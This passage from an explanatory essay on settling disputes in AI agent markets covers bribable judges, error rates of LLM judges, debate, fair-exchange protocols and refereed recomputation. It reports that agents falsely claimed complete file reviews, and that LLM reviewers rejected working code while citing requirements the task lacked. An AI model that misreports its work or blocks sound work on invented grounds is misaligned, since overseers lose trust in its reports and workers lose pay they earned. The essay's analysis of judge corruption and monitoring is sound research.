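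These stakes have to cover each open case separately. A judge with a single stake of 105 and ten open cases could collect ten bribes of 100 each and lose at most 200.

Large stakes also deter honest judges if reviewers can't distinguish bribery from error. Suppose an honest judge is wrong in 10% of its cases, and reviewers mistake half of these errors for corruption. With a stake of 105, the judge loses an average of 0.05 × 105 = 5.25 per case, which is more than its fee. Sun and colleagues also point out that if only wrongful approvals can cost a judge its stake, it may protect itself by refusing anything doubtful, which raises the false-conviction rate.

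Whether a stake can deter bribery depends on *q*, the chance that a corrupt verdict is exposed. If a judge took a bribe to approve an invented table, rerunning the code would show that the verdict was wrong. But a judge bribed to rule that leaving out the closed shops was reasonable has given an answer that an honest judge might have given. For disputes like that, *q* may be close to zero, and no stake the judge could afford would deter it from taking the bribe.

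### Who judges the judge

Somebody has to detect the corruption, which means deciding that a verdict was wrong, and dishonest rather than mistaken. The detector is therefore also a judge and can also be bribed. The same problem applies to any third party who watches the detector. This regress ends only with someone who can catch a corrupt judge without needing to be trusted, and the usual solutions differ in how close they come to that.

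Allowing appeals doesn't remove the need to trust a judge. If the loser can appeal to a second judge whose verdicts nobody reviews, a worker with a fake can lose the first case, appeal, and bribe the second judge. For that judge *q* is zero, so a stake doesn't deter it from taking the bribe. Appeals do make the first judge more honest, but the arrangement is only as trustworthy as the final judge. That role could go to a judge with a lot of other business to lose.

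Contributors to the ERC-8183 thread proposed an optional arbiter above the judge. They also proposed using a judge's forfeited stake as evidence in a compensation claim under ERC-8210, a draft insurance standard for agents. The victim could then be paid from a separate fund, even though the escrow's outcome is final. The regress would remain, because somebody would first have to decide that the judge deserved to lose its stake.

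Published reasons come closer, because they let anyone be the detector. *ERC-8183* has an optional field for a hash of the judge's reasons, and in the latest posts on the draft several developers agreed to give it a fixed form, so that outsiders can verify that nobody has altered the evidence. But unaltered evidence can still be bad. Sun and colleagues prove a related result. If the same record of an approval could accompany either good or bad work, nobody can tell from the record alone whether the approval was wrongful. Outsiders also need the work and the inputs, and the client may not want to publish its sales data. Reasons are still useful in disputes about interpretation. If a judge excuses one worker for leaving out closed shops and convicts another for the same thing, readers can see that the difference needs explaining without seeing any data.

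Audits can avoid the regress if the auditor creates the case. A market that submits an analysis it has faked knows the right verdict and doesn't need anyone's judgement. Planted fakes measure competence well, but they don't catch a judge that takes bribes but is otherwise honest. To catch that judge, the auditor has to offer it a bribe. If a judge would lose future fees of 95 and a stake of 105 when caught, it refuses a bribe of 100 as long as at least half of such offers are traps. If real offers are rare, traps can be rare too, so these audits could cost little.

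Mao and colleagues recommend watching a judge's statistics, but this is less effective against occasional corruption. If an honest judge convicts in about half of its cases, the number of convictions in 100 cases will typically vary by about five from chance alone, so a judge that sold five acquittals would look normal.

When judges compete, the check on them is customers' ability to leave rather than a higher judge. The same ability protected traders from an extortionate judge in the law merchant model. Competition works best if both parties have to agree on the judge, because a judge that favours clients or workers then loses the other side's consent. Under *ERC-8183* the client chooses alone, so judges compete mainly to please clients. Agents also can't leave a corrupt judge unless they find out that it is corrupt. A cheated client knows what happened in its own case, but others can't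 tell it apart from any other client that lost.

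## How often AI judges are wrong, and why

The accurate judge in the earlier examples convicts 90% of cheats and 10% of honest workers, and the inaccurate one convicts 60% and 40%. Each errs equally often on cheats and honest workers, but real language models can be less balanced. In one set of tests, several of them caught nearly all the faulty work but also rejected a quarter or more of the sound work. The experiments so far use programs, databases, summaries and medical answers, not contract disputes, so their results are only a rough guide to how accurate an AI judge would be in a market.

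### One reading or an investigation

The simplest AI judge reads its input once and answers. You et al. write this as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the work, *C* is whatever else the judge receives, such as the contract, and *ŷ* is the verdict. In the shop analysis, such a judge can detect that the summary contradicts the table, but not whether the table came from the sales data, because it never opens that data.

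An agentic judge starts with the same material but can look for more. It runs a check, notes what it found, and uses its notes to choose the next check or reach a verdict. For example, it might run the worker's code on the sales file, find that two estimates differ, and look for the cause. A fixed checklist also counts under the survey's definition if the verdict depends on what the checks find, but averaging five overall scores from a model doesn't.

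A judge that reads only the worker's report is easy to mislead, even unintentionally. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review large collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A judge without the log of which files the agent opened would have to trust these reports, so it would catch only a small share of this kind of bad work.

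Even when agents had opened the right file and seen every line needed to identify a defect the researchers had planted, they failed to report it about one time in six. The researchers also gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model had restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently because it recognised a familiar argument and didn't check the one on the page. An AI judge could approve a faulty analysis in the same way if the analysis looks like a standard one.

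Agentic judges do not always do better than simple ones. When You and colleagues compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks, the gains were uneven. But those benchmarks mostly measure which answers people prefer, and querying a database does little to help a judge with that.

### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

Smyth and colleagues used a judge of their own, Claude Opus 4.8, to sort the reports from the 774 incomplete reviews by whether they admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. To test the judge's reliability, they had it judge every report eight times. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 705 reports, or 91.1%.

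This shows that the verdicts were repeatable, but not that they were right. The same model read the same text each time, so if it misunderstood a sentence once, it probably misunderstood it all eight times. A judge that convicts everybody would score 100% on this test. The task was also easier than most disputes, because a program had already identified the files the agent had opened and given the judge the list.

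In 43 of the 69 cases with mixed verdicts, the judge was inconsistent about whether a report had claimed full coverage or had just not mentioned the gap. Disputes over what "last year" meant, or whether closed shops belonged in the analysis, also depend on interpretation, so an AI judge may be less consistent in them than the 91.1% suggests.

Consistency still has some value, since a verdict shouldn't depend on luck. But if a judge is this consistent, appealing to the same model with the same evidence is almost pointless, and a worker whose style the model misreads will lose every time.

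### Code reviewers that reject working code

Counting errors requires cases with known answers. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each of more than 700 programming tasks with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models read the task and one program and judged, without running the program, whether it met the requirement. In one version of the test they answered only yes or no, and in another they also had to explain a rejection and fix the code.

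The table gives the results on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks. The share of correct programs rejected is the false-conviction rate, and the share of faulty programs accepted is 100% minus the hit rate.

| Model | Correct rejected, yes/no only | Correct rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty accepted, yes/no only | Faulty accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
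| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

These models would make harsh judges. Their main fault is a high false-conviction rate, which favours the client. Asking them for explanations and fixes made them harsher. On a second set of tasks, MBPP, their false-rejection rates were between 35% and 75% when they were asked only the yes/no question.

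A judge like this would attract false complaints. Under the earlier formula, the penalty needed to deter them on a job worth 100 is about 36 when GPT-4o answers only yes or no, and about 273 when it must also explain its answer and propose a fix.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In almost half (48.2%), the models claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, they cited requirements that the task didn't contain. A judge making this mistake in the shop analysis might refuse payment because the table lacks margins of error that nobody asked for. The models claimed errors in boundary cases in 13.2% of the explanations and misread the task in 11.7%.

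Even when the models correctly rejected faulty code, they named the right type of fault only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Publishing a judge's reasons is therefore a weaker check on its verdicts than it seems, because readers will also find wrong reasons given for correct verdicts.

All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well be less harsh. The five also could not test the programs, as an agentic judge could.

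### When a false hint outweighs the evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, and they decided whether another agent had completed its task. The tasks came from five datasets, and separate automatic checks established the right answer.

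Each judge first decided a case three times without a hint, and the majority decision counted as its verdict. It then decided the case three more times after being told in its instructions that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Brown and colleagues counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset, and every judge reversed some on every dataset. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led judges to reverse about one correct verdict in ten. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still ruled the job a failure.

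A false note that the work failed raises the false-conviction rate, and a false note that it succeeded lowers the hit rate. False notes of failure were more effective on four of the five datasets. The exception was a set of software repairs in which the agents had usually left passing tests, and Brown and colleagues suspect that these tests made it harder to persuade a judge to reject the work.

In 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated properly and stated the correct conclusion, then deferred to the note. The two open-weight models more often stopped investigating too soon or made up support for the note. For the Claude models, longer investigations were weakly correlated with more changed verdicts. Difficult cases may take longer, but this result doesn't support the idea that telling a judge to look harder would solve the problem.

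This matters for disputes because every complaint asserts that the work failed. A judge might discount a claim from a client with money at stake more than a claim from a supposedly neutral expert, but Brown and colleagues didn't test that. If the judge doesn't discount the client's claim enough, just filing a complaint improves the client's chances. Appeals have a similar problem. A false claim was least persuasive when it came from an earlier AI judge, but it still moved the verdict substantially, so an appeal judge that sees the first verdict will tend to confirm it.

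### Favouring the judge's own model family

A judge may also prefer work from models like itself. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that ranks work from its own model family first may be right. Recent studies address this by comparing different judges' assessments of the same work.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked poorly.

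A judge will more often be from the same model family as the worker than be the same model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor their own family, using four open-weight families and 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. The advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for which answer human readers preferred.

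Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families favoured their own by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong preference of this kind among leading models. Its judges rated whether answers were acceptable, which may depend less on taste than ranking eight competent medical answers does.

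A judge that favours its own model family is less likely to convict a worker that runs on a related model, whether the worker is honest or cheating. If the 6.7-point preference carried over to verdicts, a judge that wrongly convicts 10% of honest workers from other families would wrongly convict only about 3% of those from its own. A client that chooses the judge could make a conviction more likely by avoiding the worker's family.

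### Do opposed advocates help?

Courts deal with one-sided claims by hearing the other side. Researchers have tested the same idea for AI in a method called debate, in which two capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. A market judge may well be weaker than the parties too, since clients hire specialists for skills that others lack.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, with three short turns each. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. By design, about half the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

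| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate between two experts led to statistically significant gains for people and GPT-5.2 and a significant loss for Gemma. The other changes could be due to chance. Even after the debate, people did only slightly better than random guessing, and the weakest model in the table did worse than random guessing.

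Hearing only one side was no better. When a single advocate argued for a randomly chosen answer, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment with human judges, found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, with accuracy rising from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but slipping from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single advocate. A judge that sees the worker's submission and explanation but never hears from the client is closer to the single-advocate condition than to a debate.

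Contract disputes may suit debate better than these questions do. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that debate helped when the advocates could see a text hidden from the judge, and didn't help consistently when they couldn't. In a contract dispute, the worker knows how it made the analysis and the client knows what it meant to order, so each can point out something the judge would have missed. But the experiment used the same model for both advocates. In a market, the party with the more persuasive model might win more often, which would favour whichever side spends more on its agent.

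The accuracy figures combine wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, so they don't show which of these errors debate reduces. The effect of debate differed even between models that started out about equally accurate, which suggests testing a particular AI judge with and without advocates before relying on advocates.

### Hidden names, swapped order and fixed criteria

Hiding a worker's name and reputation from an AI judge is easy and keeps them from influencing the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare summaries whose source labels were hidden, correct or switched. The labels changed both the verdicts and the stated reasons, even though the summaries stayed the same.

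Hiding names does much less to reduce family preference. The judges in the medical study already couldn't see names, and revealing them reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.094 positions. The preference seems to come from the text itself. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the wording of their own family's answers much better than that of other families' answers. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the measured family effect by 61%. A more direct remedy is to use a judge from a family that neither party uses, though a market with only a few leading families may not have one.

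The judges in the same study also favored whichever answer they read first, picking it 77.8% of the time. When the order was reversed, they changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs. Treating those pairs as ties cancels the advantage of going first, but it also discards whatever the judge had correctly noticed about them.

A dispute can't end in a tie, so the contract needs a default for cases where the judge sides with whichever party it hears first. Paying the worker by default would lower both the hit rate and the false-conviction rate, while refunding the client would raise both. If reversals were as common as in this study, the default would settle more cases than the judge. The study used older models to choose between two answers that were often close in quality, so a judge of clear-cut fakes should reverse itself less often.

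Giving judges fixed criteria, so that they don't invent requirements, does not remove bias. The medical judges favoured their own answers with or without a scoring guide. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference under fixed criteria, and it was strongest where the judge recognised its own output. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small models on checklists about legal compliance. The models agreed with the annotated answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and rearranging the questions lowered agreement by as much as 25 percentage points.

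Tapwal and colleagues tested a stricter procedure. They had the judge write notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, then locked the notes and allowed it to score only from them. Labels affected the judge's verdicts and reasons much less than under the ordinary procedure.

Brown and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test four remedies against their false note. They also counted how often the note corrected a verdict that would have been wrong, because a remedy that makes a judge ignore all hints also makes it ignore the helpful ones.

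| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| A short guide drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Citing evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that overturns rejections without a specific fault | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction is the best of these for most purposes. Based on the table, it improves accuracy whenever the judge's own verdict would be right in more than 58% of the cases where a hint contradicts it. But Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of hint to expect, so it would probably work less well against other kinds.

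Requiring evidence hardly helped here, perhaps because the judge had read the note before it started looking for evidence. A market could turn the complaint into a neutral question, such as whether the code reproduces the table, and have the judge lock its findings before it reads the parties' arguments. In the same study, asking a judge to check for a fault swayed it far less than telling it that the fault was there, which gives this approach some support. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on disputes.

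### Letting a test overrule the judge

Where a program can check the work, its result can override the judge's opinion. Jin and Chen did this for the models that had to give an explanation and a fix. When a model rejected a program, their filter ran the original and the proposed fix on a set of tests. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing, or made things worse, the filter reversed the rejection.

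Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances rose only slightly. GPT-4o, for example, went from accepting none of the faulty HumanEval programs to accepting 1.8%. The drop in false rejections is the largest improvement from any remedy here, but the filter used the benchmarks' own tests, which partly reveal the correct verdict. Parties to a contract have such tests only if they wrote them beforehand.

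It also matters that the test result took effect automatically, because Brown and colleagues' judges could run tests too and still set aside the results. In the shop analysis, the contract could bar the judge from finding that the estimates were invented if a rerun matches the table. The judge would then decide only questions the rerun doesn't settle, such as how the closed shops were treated.

### Bounds on bias

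Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Take a set of cases *D* and make a copy *D*′ in which one case has changed in a way that shouldn't matter, such as its formatting. If *M* gives the judge's scores for the whole set, the guarantee is

Pr[‖*M*(*D*) − *M*(*D*′)‖ > *τ*] ≤ *δ*

The probability that the scores move by more than *τ* is at most *δ*. To achieve this, the method first measures how much such changes move the judge's scores, then pulls the scores toward a common centre and adds a calibrated amount of random noise. With *τ* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.01, the adjusted scores of four judges kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

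The guarantee holds for one fixed set of cases. It covers the biases someone has measured, and unknown ones only if their effects are no larger. It also averages over random changes, whereas a party to a dispute would look for the change that helps it most. It doesn't ensure that the judge is correct, since a judge that gives everyone the same score meets the bound perfectly. For ranking models on a benchmark, the method gives a more realistic picture of how much the scores can be trusted. But in a dispute, where a pass mark decides who gets the money, the method would leave more close cases to chance because it compresses the scores and adds noise.

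### Referring uncertain cases to people

A market could let the AI judge settle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people. The easiest way to identify the uncertain cases is to ask the same model several times and check whether its verdicts differ. In Smyth and colleagues' test, this would have flagged the 69 cases with mixed verdicts, about 9% of the total. It would miss every error that the model makes consistently, which may well include invented requirements and family preference.

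Disagreement between different models should reveal more. Dussert proposes using it to trigger human review of legal compliance, but has not yet tested whether the referred cases are the ones the models get wrong. Judges from different companies can also make the same mistake, and then there is no disagreement to send the case to a human.

Stated confidence is another signal, and it is somewhat informative when the judges are human. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read a debate gave the correct verdict 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of verdicts were given with that much confidence. A market that accepted only those verdicts would have to send nearly three quarters of its cases to someone else, and a quarter of the verdicts it accepted would still be wrong.

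Human judgment is not a reliable standard either. When two language researchers independently compared 400 pairs of answers for Awuni and colleagues, they agreed on 266. An expert in retail statistics would surely judge the shop analysis better than a layperson, but an hour of the expert's time could cost more than the 100 units in dispute. Referring disputes to a human expert is therefore most practical for large jobs. For a file conversion worth 1 unit, it would never be worth the cost, so the AI judge's mistakes would go uncorrected.

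## Doing without a judge: proofs, recomputation and distributed reputation

AI judges make mistakes, and a human expert can cost more than the job in dispute, so agents have reason to look for ways to trade without either. Since at least 1980, cryptographers have studied a simpler version of the problem, which is whether two strangers can swap things without an outsider when neither disputes their quality.

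### Why two strangers can't swap fairly alone

Even when the shop analysis is finished and sound and the client has the money ready, either the worker or the client has to go first. The worker might send the analysis and not be paid, or the client might pay its 100 and not receive the analysis. In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that no fixed procedure can remove this risk without a trusted third party, an outsider whose correct behaviour the exchange depends on.

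The result depends on what "fair" means. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, start with two parties who each hold an item and a description of the item they want. A fair exchange protocol must meet three requirements:

- If both parties follow the protocol, neither wants to back out and both items match their descriptions, each party gets the other's item.
- A party that follows the protocol always reaches an end, whether the exchange succeeds or not.
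- At the end, a dishonest party never has an honest party's item while the honest party goes without.

They also sketch a proof, which they credit to Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi in 1980. Suppose a two-party protocol meets all three requirements. It has to end, so there is some round *n* in which the client first has enough information to reconstruct the analysis. The worker won't take part in round *n* unless it can already claim the payment, since otherwise it would be giving the analysis away. So after some earlier round, the worker can claim the payment but the client can't yet reconstruct the analysis. A dishonest worker could stop there, which contradicts the third requirement.

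Pagnia and Gärtner's own proof instead shows that a fair exchange protocol without a trusted party would also let computers agree on a value over a network with unlimited delays, which other researchers had already proved impossible for deterministic procedures. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that a trusted party is necessary even when messages arrive within a known time.

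Agent markets usually have an outsider, because an escrow contract runs on other people's computers. The theorem explains why they can't drop it. It is less relevant to faked work, because its definition assumes a function that can tell whether an item matches its description. Pagnia and colleagues admit that such a function is often unavailable, as when software promises "high performance", which is too vague for a program to verify.

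Even a precise test can fail if a party knows it in advance. In another of their examples, a buyer wants a text on some subject and tests for a list of keywords. A seller who sees the test can paste the keywords into any text. But if the test is secret, a dishonest buyer could write one that sends the buyer the item and then reports a failure. The third party therefore has to control what the test can do. Pagnia and colleagues add that one outsider can carry out the swap while another checks the items. A market with an escrow contract and a separate judge divides the work this way.

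### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

The third party doesn't have to handle every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed a protocol that involves it only if one side cheats or crashes. Suppose a client is buying an airline ticket with an electronic cheque. Both are digital signatures, so anyone can check whether they are valid. The exchange takes four messages:

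1. The client sends its cheque, encrypted so that only the third party can open it, and states what it expects in return.
2. The worker sends the ticket, also encrypted for the third party, with a proof that the encrypted file really contains that ticket. If the proof fails or nothing arrives, the client asks the third party to cancel.
3. The client sends the cheque itself. If it doesn't, the worker can hand the ticket to the third party and get the cheque.
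4. The worker sends the ticket itself. If it doesn't, the client can hand over the cheque and get the ticket.

The third party refuses to complete an exchange it has already cancelled. Cheating gains nothing, so most exchanges should end after the four messages without involving the third party. Either side can also force the exchange to end at any time by contacting the third party. Earlier protocols relied on deadlines, which left one party waiting too long or put the other at risk of being cheated. Workers under *ERC-8183* have the same problem, since they go unpaid if the judge lets the deadline pass.

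Asokan and colleagues assume that the third party is honest and will eventually respond. Its task is easy because a signature is either valid or not. But if the worker had encrypted a shop analysis with invented estimates, the third party could open the file without being able to tell that they were invented. Asokan and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that an independent authority certify the quality of data before a sale. That could work for a dataset with many buyers, but when each analysis is commissioned by one buyer, it means paying to inspect every analysis, including the many that nobody would have complained about.

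A refund also can't fully undo the sale of an analysis, because the client can keep a copy. Pagnia and colleagues recommend that if the third party can take back one side's item, that side should send first. In an agent market this is the client, because the escrow can return its payment. Having the client pay first protects the client well, but the worker's protection depends on the third party not granting a refund by mistake.

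### Several arbiters who don't talk to one another

If one third party might be corrupt, an obvious precaution is to appoint several and let any three out of five, say, complete an exchange. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010), prove that this doesn't reduce the need for trust under the following assumptions:

- The arbiters don't communicate, and each decides without regard to the others.
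- An arbiter that has cancelled an exchange never completes it later, and an arbiter that has completed one never cancels it.
- The arbiters have no common deadline.
- The protocol fixes which groups of arbiters can complete an exchange, and this doesn't change during a dispute.

Under these assumptions, a single corrupt arbiter is enough to make a rule like three out of five unfair. Suppose the worker is dishonest and one of the five arbiters is its friend. The worker gets the friend and two honest arbiters to complete the exchange, which gives it the payment, and asks the other two to cancel. The client also needs three arbiters, but the friend refuses and only two honest ones will still help it.

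The general argument is short. Let the client need *a* arbiters and the worker need *b*, and let *F*<sub>c</sub> and *F*<sub>w</sub> be the numbers of corrupt arbiters that a dishonest client or a dishonest worker could count on. After a dishonest worker has used *b* arbiters, the honest ones among them must be enough for the client, and the same must hold the other way round:

*a* ≤ *b* − *F*<sub>w</sub> and *b* ≤ *a* − *F*<sub>c</sub>

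Adding the two gives *F*<sub>c</sub> + *F*<sub>w</sub> ≤ 0, so neither side can have any friends among the arbiters. Five arbiters are then worse than one because there are more to corrupt.

A common deadline removes the problem. In a protocol by Gildas Avoine and Serge Vaudenay, one party has to go to the arbiters before the deadline, and every honest arbiter that helps it passes that party's item to the other party. If a cheating party needs help from even one honest arbiter, its victim therefore still receives the item. With five arbiters and a threshold of three, the protocol tolerates two corrupt arbiters on either side, and Küpçü and Lysyanskaya prove that it can't tolerate more.

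The arbiters can also exchange messages and agree on a joint decision, but the number of messages grows with the square of the number of arbiters. The result counts against asking a few unconnected arbiter agents and hoping that their number makes up for not trusting any of them. Escrow contracts, and jurors who vote through one, avoid this objection because the computers that maintain a blockchain already reach joint decisions in a similar way.

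### A protocol with no third party

*Two Party Fair Exchange*, from 2023, describes a protocol with no third party. Each party encrypts its item and sends it to the other. Each party then hides its key at a random position in a list of *M* entries, fills the rest with dummies, and reads only the entry at that same position in the other party's list. Oblivious transfer, a cryptographic method, conceals which entry it read. There is a 1 in *M* chance that both parties picked the same position, in which case both find a real key. Otherwise neither learns anything useful, and they start again with new keys.

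The worker knows first whether a round succeeded, so it can take the payment and disconnect. To protect the client, the key is locked with weaker encryption that the client can break by brute force. When the worker disappears, the client can infer that the round succeeded and that breaking the lock is worth the effort.

In the paper's example, the strong encryption would take 1,000 years to break and the weak encryption a month, so *M* is 12,000, and an exchange takes about 12,000 rounds on average. The client can't cheat by leaving early, because it doesn't know which round contained the real key. Breaking the weak encryption from every round would take about 12,000 months, or 1,000 years, the same as breaking the strong encryption.

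This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, which concerns perfect fairness in procedures without randomness. The new protocol uses randomness and is fair only against parties with limited computing power. It also requires a public estimate of one party's computing power that is reliable to within a factor of ten. According to the paper itself, the protocol may never be practical. A cheated client would get its shop analysis up to a month late, after a computation that would probably cost more than the 100 it paid.

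The protocol also assumes that both parties send what they promised and cheat only by going silent. The paper suggests enforcing this with further cryptographic proofs, which is reasonable when the item is a signature. But a worker can break the assumption by faking the analysis and still sending every message on time.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Faked work is easier to expose if another agent can repeat the calculation. If the two results differ, somebody has to find out which one is wrong, preferably without running the whole calculation a third time. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a method for this and a working prototype for Windows programs, which was tested on commercial cloud servers.

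Suppose the calculation has 1,024 steps and one agent cheats at step 700. Both agents start from the same data and record a hash of the program's complete state after each step. They agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one, so at some step they must have started from the same state and produced different ones. The referee finds that step by repeatedly asking both agents for the hash halfway through the disputed stretch. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later, and if they differ, it began earlier.

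| Round | Hash compared after step | Match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

After ten rounds, the referee takes the state both agents agree on, runs step 700 itself and checks whose result is right. The cheat can lie about any hash, but this only changes which step the referee checks. That step still begins with a state both agents accept and ends with one they dispute, and the honest agent's version is correct. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a million steps take about twenty rounds.

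The referee is a kind of judge, but the participants need to trust it very little. Anyone can repeat a single step, so a bribed referee would be easy to catch. At least for disputes of this kind, there is no need for an endless series of judges watching other judges.

The method requires at least one of the two agents to be honest. If both submit the same invented table, the referee has no disagreement to investigate. If they submit different invented tables, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) instead studies two providers who each want only to maximise their own payoff, which better describes agents in a market.

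Rerunning only some of the jobs can deter cheating, and it costs less than rerunning them all. If the referee never errs, the hit rate is 1 and the false-conviction rate is 0, so the deterrence condition for the shop analysis becomes *d* × 200 > 40. The market therefore needs to rerun slightly more than a fifth of the jobs. If each rerun costs up to 40, this adds up to about 8 to the average price of a job. The reruns won't convict an honest worker, provided that they use the same sales file and reliably give the same result.

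### Neural networks and results that don't repeat

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a second agent, but they are still very expensive for machine learning. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of proving a computation at no less than 10,000 times the cost of running it. If the worker in the shop analysis spent only 1 of its 40 on running a model, proving that part alone would cost at least 10,000.

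Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised computing for machine learning, developed Verde, which applies refereed computation to neural networks. The referee first finds the training step where two providers diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The providers send up to about a hundred hashes at once instead of halving the calculation each time, because this is quicker than many rounds of messages. With 20 saved checkpoints at each level, the providers have to repeat less than 6% of the training run to settle a dispute.

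Honest providers must get identical results, but on different hardware they often don't. Computers round decimal numbers after each operation, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. The hashes would then differ, and two honest providers would appear to disagree. Arun and colleagues wrote replacement operations that always add in the same order. These made both running and training a small Llama model about 60% slower. With two providers doing the work, the total computing time is still less than ten times that of an unchecked run.

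*TAO* (2025) narrows the dispute to one operation in the same way, but treats two results as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance set for that operation. At the end, the referee checks the result against a mathematical bound on rounding errors. If the bound is so loose that a false result could fall within it, a committee votes on whether the difference is larger than honest hardware normally produces. The participants then have to trust the committee, but only on that narrow technical question.

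Language models add another source of variation because they usually pick their words partly at random. The parties can fix the random seed and exact model version in the contract, but this works only if the second agent can run that model. It can't if the worker used a company's private model whose settings and version it doesn't control.

Recomputation can't settle disputes about quality, such as the one over the shops that closed in June, because the referee would find no step where the calculations diverge. AI debate is meant to extend the idea to such questions, but the last point in a debate may still be a matter of opinion.

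*Refereed Learning* (2025) describes a middle ground in which two competing parties help a weaker one assess the quality of a model it can't inspect. This could be useful when the contract defines quality as something measurable, such as the error of a sales forecast.

Repeatable models would also let agents check an AI judge. If the contract names the model, the seed and the evidence, another agent can rerun the judge and see whether the verdict is the same. That would catch an operator who took a bribe and altered the output, but not an error in the model's reading of the contract, because the rerun would repeat it.

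### Why a copy of the market defeats most scores

None of this helps a client choose a worker before a job starts. For that, the client needs to know workers' reputations, which a market without verdicts has to build from what agents report about one another. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 how hard it is to protect reputations built this way from Sybil identities.

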